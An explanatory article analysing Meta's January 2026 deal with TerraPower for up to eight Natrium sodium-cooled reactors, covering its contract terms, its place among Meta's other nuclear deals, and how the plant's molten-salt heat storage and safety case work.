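# Meta's January 2026 agreement with TerraPower for Natrium reactors

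## Meta, TerraPower and the demand for power behind the agreement

On 9 January 2026, Meta announced an agreement with TerraPower, the nuclear company founded by Bill Gates, for up to eight Natrium power plants in the United States. Each plant pairs a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor with molten-salt heat storage, which can raise the plant's output to 500 megawatts for several hours. Meta is funding early development of two units, which could deliver power as early as 2032, and holds rights to energy from up to six more. It wants the power for the data centres where it trains and runs its artificial intelligence (AI) models.

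### Capacity, energy and firm power

Capacity, measured in megawatts (MW), is the maximum rate at which a plant can produce electricity. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the rate of production multiplied by time, so a plant that runs at 1 MW for an hour produces 1 MWh. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

Meta is building an AI cluster called Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes it as gigawatt-scale. By October 2026 Meta had finished the first phase and was running hundreds of thousands of GPUs there (the chips that do most AI computation), with about a million planned. If the cluster drew a steady 1 GW, a round number assumed here for simplicity, it would use 24,000 MWh a day, or about 8.8 million MWh a year. One Natrium reactor at full output makes 8,280 MWh a day, so three would just cover the load, with almost no spare output to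 make up for a reactor shut down for refuelling or repair.

A big enough set of solar farms could produce the same 8.8 million MWh over a year, but not around the clock. According to Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024), the company has matched its worldwide electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020, and by late 2024 it had contracts for more than 12,000 MW of renewables. This matching compares total megawatt-hours over a year, so the totals can be equal even though the solar farms produce nothing at night. Nuclear plants are one of the few low-carbon sources of firm power, which a buyer can rely on at any hour, whatever the weather.

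AI training is poorly suited to intermittent power. A large training job runs in step across many machines, and Lee and colleagues report that a fault on a single host can slow or stop the whole job. In training Muse Wonder, one of Meta's recent models, they saw an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be about one every half hour on a job with 100,000 GPUs. The figure covers interruptions of every kind, and power cuts may be a tiny part of it, but engineers working that hard to keep the chips busy are not going to rely on power that varies with the weather.

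The Natrium reactors would supply the grid that Meta's data centres draw from, rather than connect directly to Prometheus. When Meta was looking for nuclear projects, a spokesperson said they would support its data centres in general and not particular sites, ESG Dive reported. Firm capacity helps the grid operator meet constant new demand, and whether there is enough of it is now disputed in PJM, the grid region that includes Ohio and Pennsylvania. Late in 2025, PJM's independent market monitor asked federal regulators to block new data centres from connecting until there was enough guaranteed capacity to serve them, according to Latitude Media. If regulators ever agreed, a company that had paid for firm plants would be much better placed than one that had only bought enough electricity to match its total use over the year. This seems to explain Meta's interest at least as well as any argument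 about training jobs.

Dispatchable power is power that the operator can raise or lower on demand. A Natrium plant is meant to offer both firm and dispatchable power. According to TerraPower (2026), a dual-unit plant, which has two reactors on one site, would provide 690 MW of firm power and up to 1 GW of dispatchable power. The difference comes from the heat store, which adds up to 155 MW per reactor for a little over five hours, or about 775 MWh, before the reactor has to refill it. This is also why reports of the deal give both 2.8 GW and 4 GW for all eight units. The larger figure is peak output. The store only moves energy from one hour to another, so the eight units could average no more than 2.8 GW over a week. Because a data centre's demand is nearly constant, 2.8 GW is the relevant figure for supplying one.

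### Meta's request for proposals

Meta announced on 3 December 2024 that it would invite nuclear developers to submit proposals for 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States, with deliveries starting in the early 2030s. A typical US nuclear plant has a capacity of about 1 GW, according to Reuters' *Meta seeks nuclear power developers for reactors to start in early 2030s* (2024).

Meta had bought wind and solar power for over a decade, but it said nuclear called for a different approach because the plants need more capital, take longer to develop, face more regulation and run for longer. A solar project can be well advanced before a buyer commits, but construction of a new nuclear plant is unlikely to start without one, so Meta said it had to engage earlier in a project's life. It also wanted partners who could build several units, because it expected costs to fall with repetition.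 Both preferences fit a deal like the one with TerraPower, in which the customer funds development work and the developer offers a series of identical plants.

The process moved quickly at first. According to Meta's *Nuclear Energy RFP Qualification Intake*, the intake form was open to developers of large reactors and of small modular ones (smaller units that their makers hope to produce in series), and Meta had closed it by 3 January 2025. Initial proposals were due on 7 February. Developers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the request for proposals, so outsiders have no good way to check how Meta compared the bids.

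In June 2025 Meta (2025) reported more than 50 qualified submissions, covering sites in over 20 states. It had a shortlist by then and hoped to finish within the year, a target it missed by nine days. It also said it was giving priority to sites where development could move fast and with high certainty. The result seems slightly inconsistent with that priority, since TerraPower and Meta had no site for their first two units when they announced the agreement. A TerraPower vice-president told GeekWire they were still "looking all over the country". Meta seems to have given more weight to confidence in the design than to having a site. It signed with another advanced reactor developer, Oklo, at the same time, so the vice-president was not quite right to say that Meta had chosen TerraPower "out of all other advanced reactor developers".

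### The three agreements of 9 January 2026

Meta announced agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo together, and described all three as results of the request for proposals. It said they would provide up to 6.6 GW of new and existing capacity by 2035. *Meta to support 6.6 GW of nuclear across 3 companies* (Camacho, 2026) compares that with the power used by 5.4 million homes.

Vistra, a power company whose reactors already run, signed 20-year power purchase agreements (PPAs) with Meta, which are contracts to buy a plant's electricity on set terms (Vistra, 2026). They cover 2,176 MW from the Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio, plus 433 MW that Vistra intends to add by upgrading equipment at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Deliveries from the existing capacity were to start in late 2026 and reach full volume by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Vistra,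 Meta Strike 20-Year Nuclear Power Deal Amid Rising AI Demand* (2026). The last of the upgrades would follow by 2034. All three plants were heading for closure as recently as 2020, before Vistra owned them, so Meta is paying partly to keep them open.

Oklo, a start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, plans a campus of up to 1.2 GW in Pike County, Ohio. Its reactors are also sodium-cooled but much smaller, at 75 MW each, so the full campus would need sixteen. The agreement lets Meta pay in advance for power, and Oklo (2026) said it would use the money to secure fuel and advance the first phase, which it hopes to have running as early as 2030. In a July 2026 fact sheet, Oklo (2026) listed site development and pre-construction as starting that year and kept 2034 as the date for the full 1.2 GW.

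Adding up the companies' own figures gives 6,569 MW, which divides as follows (the shares are rounded).

| Part of the total | Capacity | Share | Position when announced | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra, existing output | 2,176 MW | 33% | Running | From late 2026 |
| Vistra, upgrades | 433 MW | 7% | Planned | By 2034 |
| TerraPower, first two units | Up to 690 MW | 11% | No site or construction permit | As early as 2032 |
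| TerraPower, six further units | Up to 2,070 MW | 32% | Rights to energy only | Target of 2035 |
| Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | 18% | Land bought, no construction permit | 2030 to 2034 |

TerraPower accounts for 42% of the 6.6 GW, the largest share of the three companies, and for 63% of the roughly 4.4 GW that does not exist yet. But three-quarters of TerraPower's share comes from units for which Meta only has rights to the energy. The two units whose development Meta is funding make up about a tenth of the total. Only the first row of the table covers electricity that was already being generated in January 2026. The 6.6 GW is best read as a maximum, and most of the doubt about how much of it will be delivered concerns TerraPower and Oklo.

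A fourth agreement often comes up alongside these but is not part of the 6.6 GW. In June 2025, outside the request for proposals, Meta signed a 20-year PPA with Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, for the output of its Clinton plant in Illinois. It covers 1,121 MW from June 2027, including 30 MW from an upgrade. Constellation had been on course to close Clinton in 2017 after years of losses, until Illinois created a subsidy that electricity customers pay for (Constellation, 2025). The subsidy runs out in mid-2027, and Meta's payments will in effect replace it. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* classes the contract as a virtual PPA, in which the buyer takes no physical delivery. The plant keeps selling into the local grid, and the buyer and seller settle in cash.

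Meta's rivals have made similar deals. Microsoft signed with Constellation in 2024 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Amazon has invested in the reactor developer X-energy, and Google has backed another, Kairos Power. Restarted and existing plants can deliver power within a few years, but few are left to contract. A company that wants several more gigawatts of nuclear power in the 2030s needs new reactors built.

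### TerraPower

Gates founded TerraPower, of Bellevue, Washington, with a group of associates in 2006. He was still its chairman in August 2026 (TerraPower, 2026) and is one of its main investors. Its other investors include Nvidia's venture arm. The Natrium reactor is a joint technology of TerraPower and GE Vernova Hitachi Nuclear Energy, a long-established reactor supplier. It draws on an experimental sodium-cooled reactor that ran in Idaho for nearly 30 years, so the basic approach is older than the company.

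When Meta signed the agreement, nearly twenty years after TerraPower's founding, the company had no commercial reactor in operation. It is building its first, Kemmerer Unit 1, near a retiring coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the US Department of Energy is sharing the cost. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, TerraPower began non-nuclear construction in June 2024 and, as of January 2026, expected to finish the plant in 2030. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US civilian reactors, had completed their final safety evaluation in December 2025, but the commission had not yet issued the construction permit when Meta signed.

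Chris Levesque, TerraPower's chief executive, said in January that the company had completed its design, established its supply chain and cleared key regulatory milestones, and was therefore ready to deliver a series of plants. Latitude Media called the timelines of both TerraPower and Oklo aggressive, "perhaps implausibly so", since neither had a construction permit for an advanced reactor. Urvi Parekh, Meta's head of global energy, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was "very eyes-wide-open that the schedule is challenging". Kemmerer's schedule allowed six years from first groundwork to completion. At that pace, units due in 2032 would have to break ground in 2026, but they had no site when that year began.

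Between the signed agreement and electricity for Meta, the two companies, their suppliers and the regulator have these tasks to complete:

1. Settle the terms of sale. Neither company's January announcement gave a price for the power.
2. Choose a site for the first two units, and later for any others.
3. Obtain the NRC's approval to build each reactor and then to run it.
4. Secure fuel. Natrium reactors use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains more of the fissile isotope uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel.
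5. Build the plants, starting with Kemmerer Unit 1. TerraPower signed a framework agreement with the South Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction in August 2026 to support later units. A month later it parted from Bechtel at Kemmerer and said it would rebid the main construction contract there, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026).
6. Pay for them. Meta's funding supports the development of two units, and Meta itself presented the agreement as something that would help TerraPower raise capital.

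## What Meta agreed to: two units and rights to energy from six more

Meta's January 2026 agreement with TerraPower supports early development of two Natrium units and gives Meta rights to energy from up to six more. Both companies describe these terms in their announcements, though TerraPower also used "Agreement for 8" in its headline and "up to 8" plants in the sentence below it. The two-part description is more reliable because "up to 8" would still be accurate if TerraPower built only two reactors for Meta, or none.

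### Funding, rights and target dates

Meta has clearly agreed only to pay for work on the first two units, and the companies are vague about how much work. TerraPower wrote at one point that Meta would provide money "to support the deployment of the Natrium plants", which could include building them, and at another that the agreement supports "early development activities". For a nuclear plant, early development usually means choosing and studying a site, fitting the design to it, preparing the licence application and applying for a grid connection. It may also include deposits on parts that take years to make. All this costs far less than construction. The narrower phrase is probably the right one, because if Meta had agreed to pay for two whole reactors, it would have had every reason to announce it.

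Meta has "rights for energy" from the other six units. Neither company wrote that Meta will fund any work on these units, or that TerraPower has to build them. Both companies attach the rights only to these six, and neither has said what claim Meta has on power from the first two. Meta presumably expects to buy that power as well, because it is funding those two units and TerraPower wrote that the deal "would provide" Meta with up to 2.8 GW, which takes all eight.

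The dates are less firm than most reports suggest. The first units could come "as early as 2032", but neither company gave a latest date. The 2035 date for the other six is a target that appears in Meta's announcement but not in TerraPower's. GeekWire's *Seattle area nuclear company TerraPower signs deal with Meta*, which draws on an interview with a TerraPower vice-president, also gives 2035 for all eight, if TerraPower builds them all. Neither company has mentioned a penalty for missing either date.

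The meaning of "delivery" here is uncertain. TerraPower expects to complete Kemmerer Unit 1 in 2030, but Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power* reports that the company plans to load fuel there around 2030 and start commercial operation in 2031. If the Meta delivery dates refer to finished plants, steady power could come about a year later.

### Unit count and capacity

All the capacity figures in the two announcements come from multiplying the output of one reactor.

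| Units | Firm output at 345 MW each | As the companies round it | Peak output at 500 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 690 MW | 690 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Six further units | 2,070 MW | 2.1 GW | 3,000 MW |
| All eight | 2,760 MW | 2.8 GW | 4,000 MW |

Meta describes the difference between the two totals as "an additional 1.2 GW of built-in storage". This figure (8 × 155 MW = 1,240 MW) is the extra power the plants can deliver while their heat stores last, not the amount of energy they can store. The eight stores would hold about 6,200 MWh, at about 775 MWh each.

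The two funded units would meet 69% of the steady 1 GW load assumed earlier for Prometheus when both were at full output, and about 35% when one was down for refuelling. Meta would need some of the six further units, or power from elsewhere, to supply the rest.

The eight plants would need fewer than eight sites, because TerraPower counts each reactor as a plant and intends to put the first two on one site. Eight reactors built in pairs would need four sites, but neither company has said how it would group the other six. Kemmerer Unit 1 is not one of the eight, as the companies describe the first two units for Meta as new and the other six as additional to those.

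In August 2026, TerraPower chose Hyundai Engineering & Construction to build up to eight future Natrium reactors, the same number as in the Meta agreement. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower expands cooperation with Korean partners* (2026) does not connect the two agreements. It describes a fleet for the United States and "select international markets", whereas all of Meta's units would be in the United States. Some of the reactors may well be the same, but until TerraPower confirms this, the Hyundai agreement is not evidence that Meta has turned its rights into firm commitments.

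### Development funding, energy rights and purchase agreements

A customer that funds development has to pay for an agreed set of early tasks, which the developer has to carry out. The funding alone does not require the customer to buy power or the developer to build a plant, though either may have agreed to more in a separate clause.

Amazon's arrangement with X-energy is the closest comparison. Amazon is funding early work on Cascade, a planned plant near Richland, Washington, and has a right to buy power from its first 320 MW. X-energy called the arrangement preliminary and dependent on Amazon's money in its quarterly report to investors, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). Some of Amazon's funding for X-energy's projects is conditional and arrives in stages as the developers meet milestones. X-energy bears some development costs that it may never recover.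 Meta's funding for TerraPower may well work similarly, since paying in stages lets a customer stop early if a project goes badly, but neither company has said so.

"Rights for energy" could mean several things. An option would let Meta require TerraPower to sell it the energy on terms already agreed. A right of first refusal would only let Meta match another buyer's offer. A right of first offer would be weaker still, requiring only that TerraPower approach Meta before anyone else. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta turns to nuclear power to fuel AI* describes the deal as including "options for significant future expansion". That is a reasonable guess, but neither company used the word "option".

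The difference between an option and a right of first refusal could be worth a lot of money. Suppose TerraPower builds all six further units and they run at 90% of full output over a year, producing about 16.3 million MWh. If Meta held an option at $100 per MWh (a price invented for this example) and the market price rose to $120, using the option would save it about $326 million a year. If the market price fell to $80, Meta would let the option lapse and buy elsewhere. With a right of first refusal, Meta would pay roughly the market price in both cases and gain only priority over other buyers.

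None of these rights would normally oblige TerraPower to build anything. Meta's agreement with Oklo seems to go further, because it includes prepayment for power. But according to AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's third-quarter results for 2026, the prepayment and a reservation of capacity are binding, while there is no binding commitment to build the reactor. If Oklo isn't bound to build even with prepayment, it would be surprising for TerraPower to have promised six more reactors in return for a right that Meta may never use.

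A PPA commits both sides to a sale. Meta's 20-year PPAs with Vistra include details that the TerraPower announcements lack. Vistra listed the capacity by plant: 1,268 MW from Perry and 908 MW from Davis-Besse, plus upgrades of 213 MW at Perry, 80 MW at Davis-Besse and 140 MW at Beaver Valley. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* reported that Vistra also gave separate dates for Perry (December 2026) and Davis-Besse (December 2027). Meta's wording reflects the difference between the deals, since it wrote that it would "purchase" energy from Vistra but used "funding" and "rights" for TerraPower.

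| Type of agreement | What the customer must do | What the developer or owner must do | Where Meta has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development funding | Pay for agreed early work | Carry out that work | TerraPower, first two units |
| Energy rights | Usually nothing until it uses them, apart from any fee | Offer or reserve energy from units it builds | TerraPower, six further units |
| Prepayment | Pay now for power it may receive later | Count the money towards that power | Oklo |
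| PPA | Buy the output on set terms | Sell the output on those terms | Vistra and Constellation |

A PPA would still not guarantee that TerraPower's plants get built. A contract for an unbuilt plant usually sets conditions, such as a deadline for starting operation, and lets one or both sides leave if the project fails to meet them. Meta (2024) described its part in new wind and solar projects as buying the energy once developers have built the projects and started running them. A PPA would, however, generally remove Meta's option to decline the energy if it finds cheaper power or needs less than it expected.

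### Terms that the companies have not disclosed

CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers* reported that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. A few days later Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) judged the TerraPower terms "less developed" than Oklo's, partly because none of the eight units had a location. So some of what is missing may be secret, and some of it the companies may not have settled. The main gaps are these:

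- The sum that Meta will pay. Without it there is no way to tell whether Meta is covering most of the early work or a small part.
- The payment schedule, including whether Meta pays in stages and what TerraPower has to achieve before each one.
- The price of the power, or a formula for setting it.
- The exit terms. Meta may be able to stop paying if costs rise or the NRC is slow, and it may or may not get any money back.
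- Who will own the plants. Meta's request for proposals sought partners to finance, build and operate them, so Meta probably does not intend to be the owner. That still leaves TerraPower, a utility, or a company set up for each project.
- Whether a PPA already exists for the first two units. Neither company has mentioned one, and both had good reason to if they had signed it, so there probably was none in January.

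Meta's accounts narrow this only slightly. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter report, Meta put its non-cancelable contractual commitments at $237.67 billion at the end of March. It said they were mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware, and did not mention TerraPower or nuclear power in that passage. The omission does not show that the TerraPower commitment is small or cancelable, because a hypothetical $500 million payment would be 0.2% of the total and could easily be included without being named. According to BTW Media, the total rose to $349.31 billion in the second quarter, which makes a single energy deal even harder to identify.

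According to the same note, Meta has agreements lasting from three to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy, with no fixed or minimum volume, and its spending depends on how much it buys. Meta calls nuclear power clean, so these agreements may include the Vistra and Constellation contracts, though the note does not list them. If a future TerraPower PPA followed the same pattern, Meta would owe nothing for electricity from a plant that was late or never finished. Its main loss from a failed project would be the development money.

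Eric Chung, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, told Power Magazine that Meta seemed to be absorbing cost and schedule risk in the TerraPower and Oklo deals, though he could not be sure without seeing the terms. He is probably right about the early work, but it is harder to agree about construction, where most of the money is spent and the large overruns happen, because nothing public commits Meta to pay for it. Chung also argued that the companies may need to publish some of their terms. Electricity customers in New Hampshire and Connecticut already subsidise nuclear plants under state law, and he asked what would happen if overruns grew so large that the companies sought similar help.

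### The supposed link to Prometheus

Many reports in January said that the TerraPower reactors were for Prometheus. CBS News and Dalton's *Meta Announces 6.6 GW Of Nuclear Energy Projects To Power AI Revolution* (2026) said the same of all three nuclear agreements. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Invest in Nuclear Plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania for AI* (2026) placed the projects covered by all three agreements in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

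The likely origin is Meta's statement in its announcement that the projects would deliver power to "the grids that support our operations", with Prometheus as an example of those operations. The statement covers Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower together, and it refers to grids in the plural. Where Meta discusses each company separately, it names PJM, Ohio's grid region, for Vistra and Oklo. It names no grid for TerraPower, and it would have been hard to name one while the two companies were still looking for a site.

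The site matters because the mainland United States has three large grids, in the east, the west and Texas, with only small links between them. In 2025 TerraPower signed preliminary agreements to explore sites in Utah and Kansas, according to Nuclear News. A reactor in Utah would feed the western grid, and almost none of its output could reach Ohio. It could still fit Meta's sentence, since Meta also has a data centre in Utah. Kansas is in the eastern grid but outside PJM.

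The dates also make the link doubtful. Prometheus began running more than five years before the earliest date for a TerraPower unit, so it has to get its power from other plants in the meantime. If TerraPower chooses a site in PJM, the reactors will help supply the grid Prometheus uses, but until then the link is a guess about where they will be built.

### Documents that would show a firm purchase

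The clearest evidence would be a signed PPA for a named Natrium plant, announced with the plant's capacity, the contract length and an expected start date. The price might well stay secret, as it often does in such contracts. For the first two units, the announcement would probably list 690 MW at one site. For the other six, the evidence could be a notice that Meta had used its rights, or a new PPA for each pair of units. An announcement that Meta "supports" or "advances" another project, without a volume or contract length, would not be enough.

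If Meta reported a fixed or minimum purchase of nuclear power from TerraPower's plants in its quarterly accounts, that would confirm a firm commitment to buy. The absence of such a report would be only weak evidence against one, because a contract under which Meta pays only for the power it receives might never appear in the total of non-cancelable commitments.

Other public filings could reveal the remaining terms. An application to the NRC has to identify the applicant and the plant's owner, though it would not prove that anyone had agreed to buy the power. If the owner is a regulated utility, it would probably need state regulators to approve a special contract with Meta. The regulators' records are usually public, with the prices blacked out, and could include the minimum purchase and the exit terms.

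Amazon's experience suggests that this can take a long time. It agreed to fund the first phase of Cascade in October 2024, and by the end of November 2026 no one had disclosed a price, a contract length or a delivery date for the power, Voltgrid News reported. There was also no decision to build. TerraPower's design is further through licensing, so its first two units may move faster. At Kemmerer's planned pace of six years, the six further units would have to break ground around 2029 to be ready in 2035. Lenders are unlikely to finance construction without a committed buyer, so if Meta has signed no PPAs for those units by then, they will probably miss the 2035 target.

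## How a Natrium plant makes and stores power

In a Natrium plant, fission heats liquid sodium, which heats molten salt, which boils water for a steam turbine. The reactor produces 840 MW of heat, and the plant generates 345 MW of electricity from it, an efficiency of about 41%. Tanks of salt between the reactor and the turbine store heat. TerraPower calls the reactor and its sodium systems the "nuclear island" and calls the salt tanks, steam generators and turbine the "energy island".

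### From the fuel to the turbine

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons to continue the chain reaction. The water in an ordinary reactor cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Sodium hardly slows neutrons, so a sodium-cooled "fast" reactor needs richer fuel to keep the reaction going, which is why Natrium uses HALEU.

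The fuel is a metal alloy of uranium with 10% zirconium, according to the NRC's *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*. It sits in steel tubes, with liquid sodium filling the gap between the fuel and the tube. Metal fuel conducts heat far better than the uranium oxide used in most reactors, so its center stays cooler and it holds less heat that could escape in an accident.

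From the fuel, the heat reaches the turbine in six steps:

1. Pumps push sodium up through the core, which sits in a pool of about 800 cubic metres of it. The sodium enters the core at 390°C and leaves at 540°C, according to Neider (2021), in *Presentation to National Academy of Sciences Engineering and Medicine*, a set of TerraPower slides. To carry away 840 MW with a rise of 150°C, the pumps have to move about 4.4 tonnes of sodium a second.
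2. A heat exchanger in the pool passes the heat to a second, separate loop of sodium. Neutrons make the pool sodium radioactive, and the second loop means that it never has to leave the nuclear island. The second loop is at slightly higher pressure, so a leak between the two would push clean sodium into the pool and not the other way round.
3. The second loop carries the heat to the sodium-salt heat exchanger, where it warms a mixture of 60% sodium nitrate and 40% potassium nitrate. Solar plants use the same salt.
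4. The heated salt flows into the hot tank and waits there until the operator wants it.
5. Pumps send salt from the hot tank to the steam generators, and the steam drives the turbine. TerraPower's Berz, Petroski and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Natrium sodium fast reactor plants to supply heat and power*, put the most efficient steam conditions at about 1,900 psi and 926°F, or 131 bar and 497°C.
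6. The cooled salt goes to the cold tank, and from there back to the sodium-salt heat exchanger.

Heat flows only from hotter to cooler material, so these figures also limit the tank temperatures. The hot salt must be hotter than the 497°C steam and cooler than the 540°C sodium. The cold salt must stay above 238°C, the bottom of its working range, and below 390°C, the temperature at which sodium returns to the core.

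The plant is efficient mostly because of its high temperature. A heat engine can convert at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the plant rejects waste heat at 30°C, the limit is 63% for a source at 540°C and 51% for one at 345°C, the primary temperature Berz and colleagues give for an ordinary reactor. Real plants fall well short of these limits. The paper gives net efficiencies of 41% for Natrium and about 31% for ordinary reactors, so Natrium gets roughly a third more electricity from the same heat.

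The 345 MW is a nominal figure. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, gives 336 MW of steady output for Kemmerer Unit 1 in its letter *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*. Output also falls in hot weather, because the cooling tower relies on outside air. For a site on the US Gulf Coast in summer, Berz and colleagues calculated that three reactors would produce 961 MW, or 320 MW each. Two units there would supply about 640 MW on a hot day, 50 MW less than the 690 MW in the Meta agreement. The loss would be smaller in a cooler place, but many grids are shortest of power on hot afternoons.

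### Why the reactor and turbine are separate

In an ordinary nuclear plant, the reactor's heat goes almost straight to the turbine. If the operator wants less electricity, it has to turn the reactor down or throw heat away. Most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed, so turning the reactor down saves little money, and owners prefer to run at full power.

The salt tanks let a Natrium reactor stay at full power while the turbine follows demand. Running steadily also spares the fuel and the vessel repeated heating and cooling. When the turbine uses less heat than the reactor produces, the hot tank fills and the cold tank empties. When it uses more, the reverse happens. Berz and colleagues report that output can range from 30% to 150% of normal while the reactor stays at 100%. TerraPower's *The Next Generation of Power Is Here* (2025) gives a similar range of 100 to 500 MW and says output can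 change by 10% a minute.

The size of the heat store limits how long the reactor and turbine can run independently. When the turbine generates 500 MW of electricity, it uses about 1,220 MW of heat, with 840 MW coming from the reactor and about 380 MW from the store. Over 5.5 hours, the store supplies roughly 2,080 MWh of heat. If the turbine broke down while the store was empty, the reactor could continue at full power for about two and a half hours before the hot tank was full, but it would have no such margin if the store was already full. According to the NRC's *The Facility*, a draft chapter of the staff's safety evaluation, failures on the energy island lead to either an automatic, controlled reduction in reactor power or a scram, which is a rapid shutdown. The staff found that the reactor stays safe in all these cases without help from the salt or steam systems.

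That finding is why TerraPower hopes construction will be cheaper. Nuclear safety equipment has to meet special standards for design, materials, inspection and record-keeping, which add cost and time. Because the reactor does not depend on the energy island for safety, TerraPower can build the island to ordinary industrial standards, with contractors who have never worked on a nuclear plant, while it builds the reactor. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, Levesque said that Wyoming, not the NRC, oversees about two-thirds of the Kemmerer plant. In May 2025 the NRC also exempted work on the energy island from its definition of construction, so TerraPower could start that work without waiting for the reactor's permit.

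How much money this saves is much less clear. Neider compared 20 cubic metres of nuclear-grade concrete per megawatt for Natrium with 105 for the alternative, or about 6,900 against 36,000 cubic metres for a 345 MW plant. TerraPower's brochure claims about 50% less concrete, steel and on-site labour than unnamed "competitors". Both are the company's own estimates for a plant that nobody had built. The design also adds a second sodium loop, a new kind of heat exchanger, salt tanks and a turbine big enough for 500 MW, which an ordinary plant does without. Their cost would reduce any savings, and TerraPower's material and labour figures don't measure it.

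Natrium stores heat in tanks of molten salt, a proven technology that solar plants have used since 2008, starting with Andasol 1 in Spain. TerraPower argues that Natrium's tanks will be under less strain because a reactor supplies heat more steadily than the sun. This is probably right about temperature swings, but salt tanks still fail. The Crescent Dunes solar plant in Nevada lost months of production after its hot tank leaked in 2016. Natrium would need about 25,000 tonnes of salt to store 2,080 MWh of heat if the temperatures of its tanks differed by 200°C, a round number chosen for illustration.

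### One day of storage

Suppose one unit sells 500 MW for 5.5 hours in the evening, and ignore all losses. This is 155 MW more than its steady output of 345 MW, so the store must supply 155 × 5.5 = 852.5 MWh. To refill the store, the operator runs the turbine at 245 MW for about 8.5 hours, which leaves enough heat to generate another 100 MW. For the other ten hours, the plant runs at 345 MW.

| Part of the day | Hours | Output | Electricity sold | Compared with steady running |
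|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling the store | 8.5 | 245 MW | 2,082.5 MWh | 850 MWh less |
| Steady running | 10 | 345 MW | 3,450 MWh | No difference |
| Evening peak | 5.5 | 500 MW | 2,750 MWh | 852.5 MWh more |
| Whole day | 24 | 345 MW on average | 8,282.5 MWh | 2.5 MWh more |

The 2.5 MWh left over comes from rounding the refill time, which is exactly 8.525 hours. A plant that ran at 345 MW all day would sell the same amount, 8,280 MWh. A real plant would sell slightly less electricity if it used its heat storage, because the tanks lose some heat and a turbine is less efficient away from the output it was designed for.

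The size of the store depends on how long the boost lasts, and sources differ on this. TerraPower's brochure gives more than 5.5 hours. *Nuclear startup TerraPower is moving fast. Some say too fast* (Camacho, 2026) gives a little over four, which would be nearer 650 MWh. The 775 MWh used earlier is based on a round five hours. TerraPower can change the size for each customer by adding or removing tanks, so the stores at Meta's plants may not match the one at Kemmerer.

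### What the storage is worth

Storage has almost no benefit for a data centre with a constant load. Berz and colleagues at TerraPower reached the same conclusion when they designed a three-reactor plant for a chemical works with a normal demand of 700 MW. They found no need for significant storage because demand hardly varied over a typical day, and included only enough to cover short fluctuations and fill the pipes at start-up.

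If the reactor shut down when the hot tank was full, the plant could keep supplying 345 MW for about two and a half hours, giving grid operators time to start other plants. The stored heat would do little for longer outages. Berz and colleagues assumed that each reactor would stop for refuelling every 24 months, and that a three-reactor plant would have one reactor down 17.3% of the time, which works out at about 42 days per outage. A dual-unit plant would therefore average 42 days a year with only one reactor running, before counting any breakdowns.

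The outages could also come more often in the early years. The 24-month interval depends on an advanced fuel that TerraPower expects to have licensed in the early 2030s. In 2021, Neider expected Kemmerer to need refuelling every 12 months with its first fuel.

Storage is worth more on a grid where prices vary. At invented prices of $30 per MWh while the store refills and $80 in the evening, moving 850 MWh would earn an extra $42,500 a day, or about $14.6 million a year if the plant ran 94% of the time. At an average price of $50, the plant's total sales would be about $142 million, so storage would add about a tenth. The gain would be larger on grids with a lot of solar power, where midday prices can be close to zero. Some grid operators, including PJM, also pay for capacity that is available when supplies are tight, and the extra 155 MW might earn as much from those payments as from moving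 power to the evening. If prices hardly varied, moving power would earn little, but the owner would still have to pay for the tanks and for a turbine 45% bigger than the reactor needs.

Meta's own reason to want storage is that it buys so much solar power, which storage makes easier to combine with nuclear power. For example, a steady 1 GW load could draw on a dual-unit plant and some solar farms. By day, the two reactors could run their turbines at 490 MW while the solar farms supplied 510 MW. In the evening, the plant could supply the full 1,000 MW for 5.5 hours. For the remaining ten hours of the night, it would be back at 690 MW, and Meta would need 310 MW from a third source.

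The benefit of storage goes to whoever controls the turbine's output and keeps the revenue. A contract that paid the same price at every hour would give the seller no reason to use the storage. If Meta's eventual purchase agreement covers only steady output, the plant's owner could sell the extra power produced at the evening peak to other buyers, and the storage would help pay for the plant without supplying Meta.

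### The safety case

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. In a Natrium reactor, this heat would be about 50 MW at first and under 10 MW a day later. If the heat isn't removed, the fuel will eventually melt, as happened at Fukushima in 2011 after the plant lost power to its cooling pumps.

TerraPower's safety case starts with the coolant, liquid sodium. Water in a typical pressurised reactor stays liquid only because it is kept at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, so when a pipe breaks, much of it flashes into steam and escapes. Sodium boils at 880°C, 340°C above Natrium's normal maximum, so it stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure, and a leak would drip or pour rather than burst out. The reactor vessel also has no openings below the surface of the sodium pool, and a second "guard" vessel surrounds it to catch any sodium that leaks.

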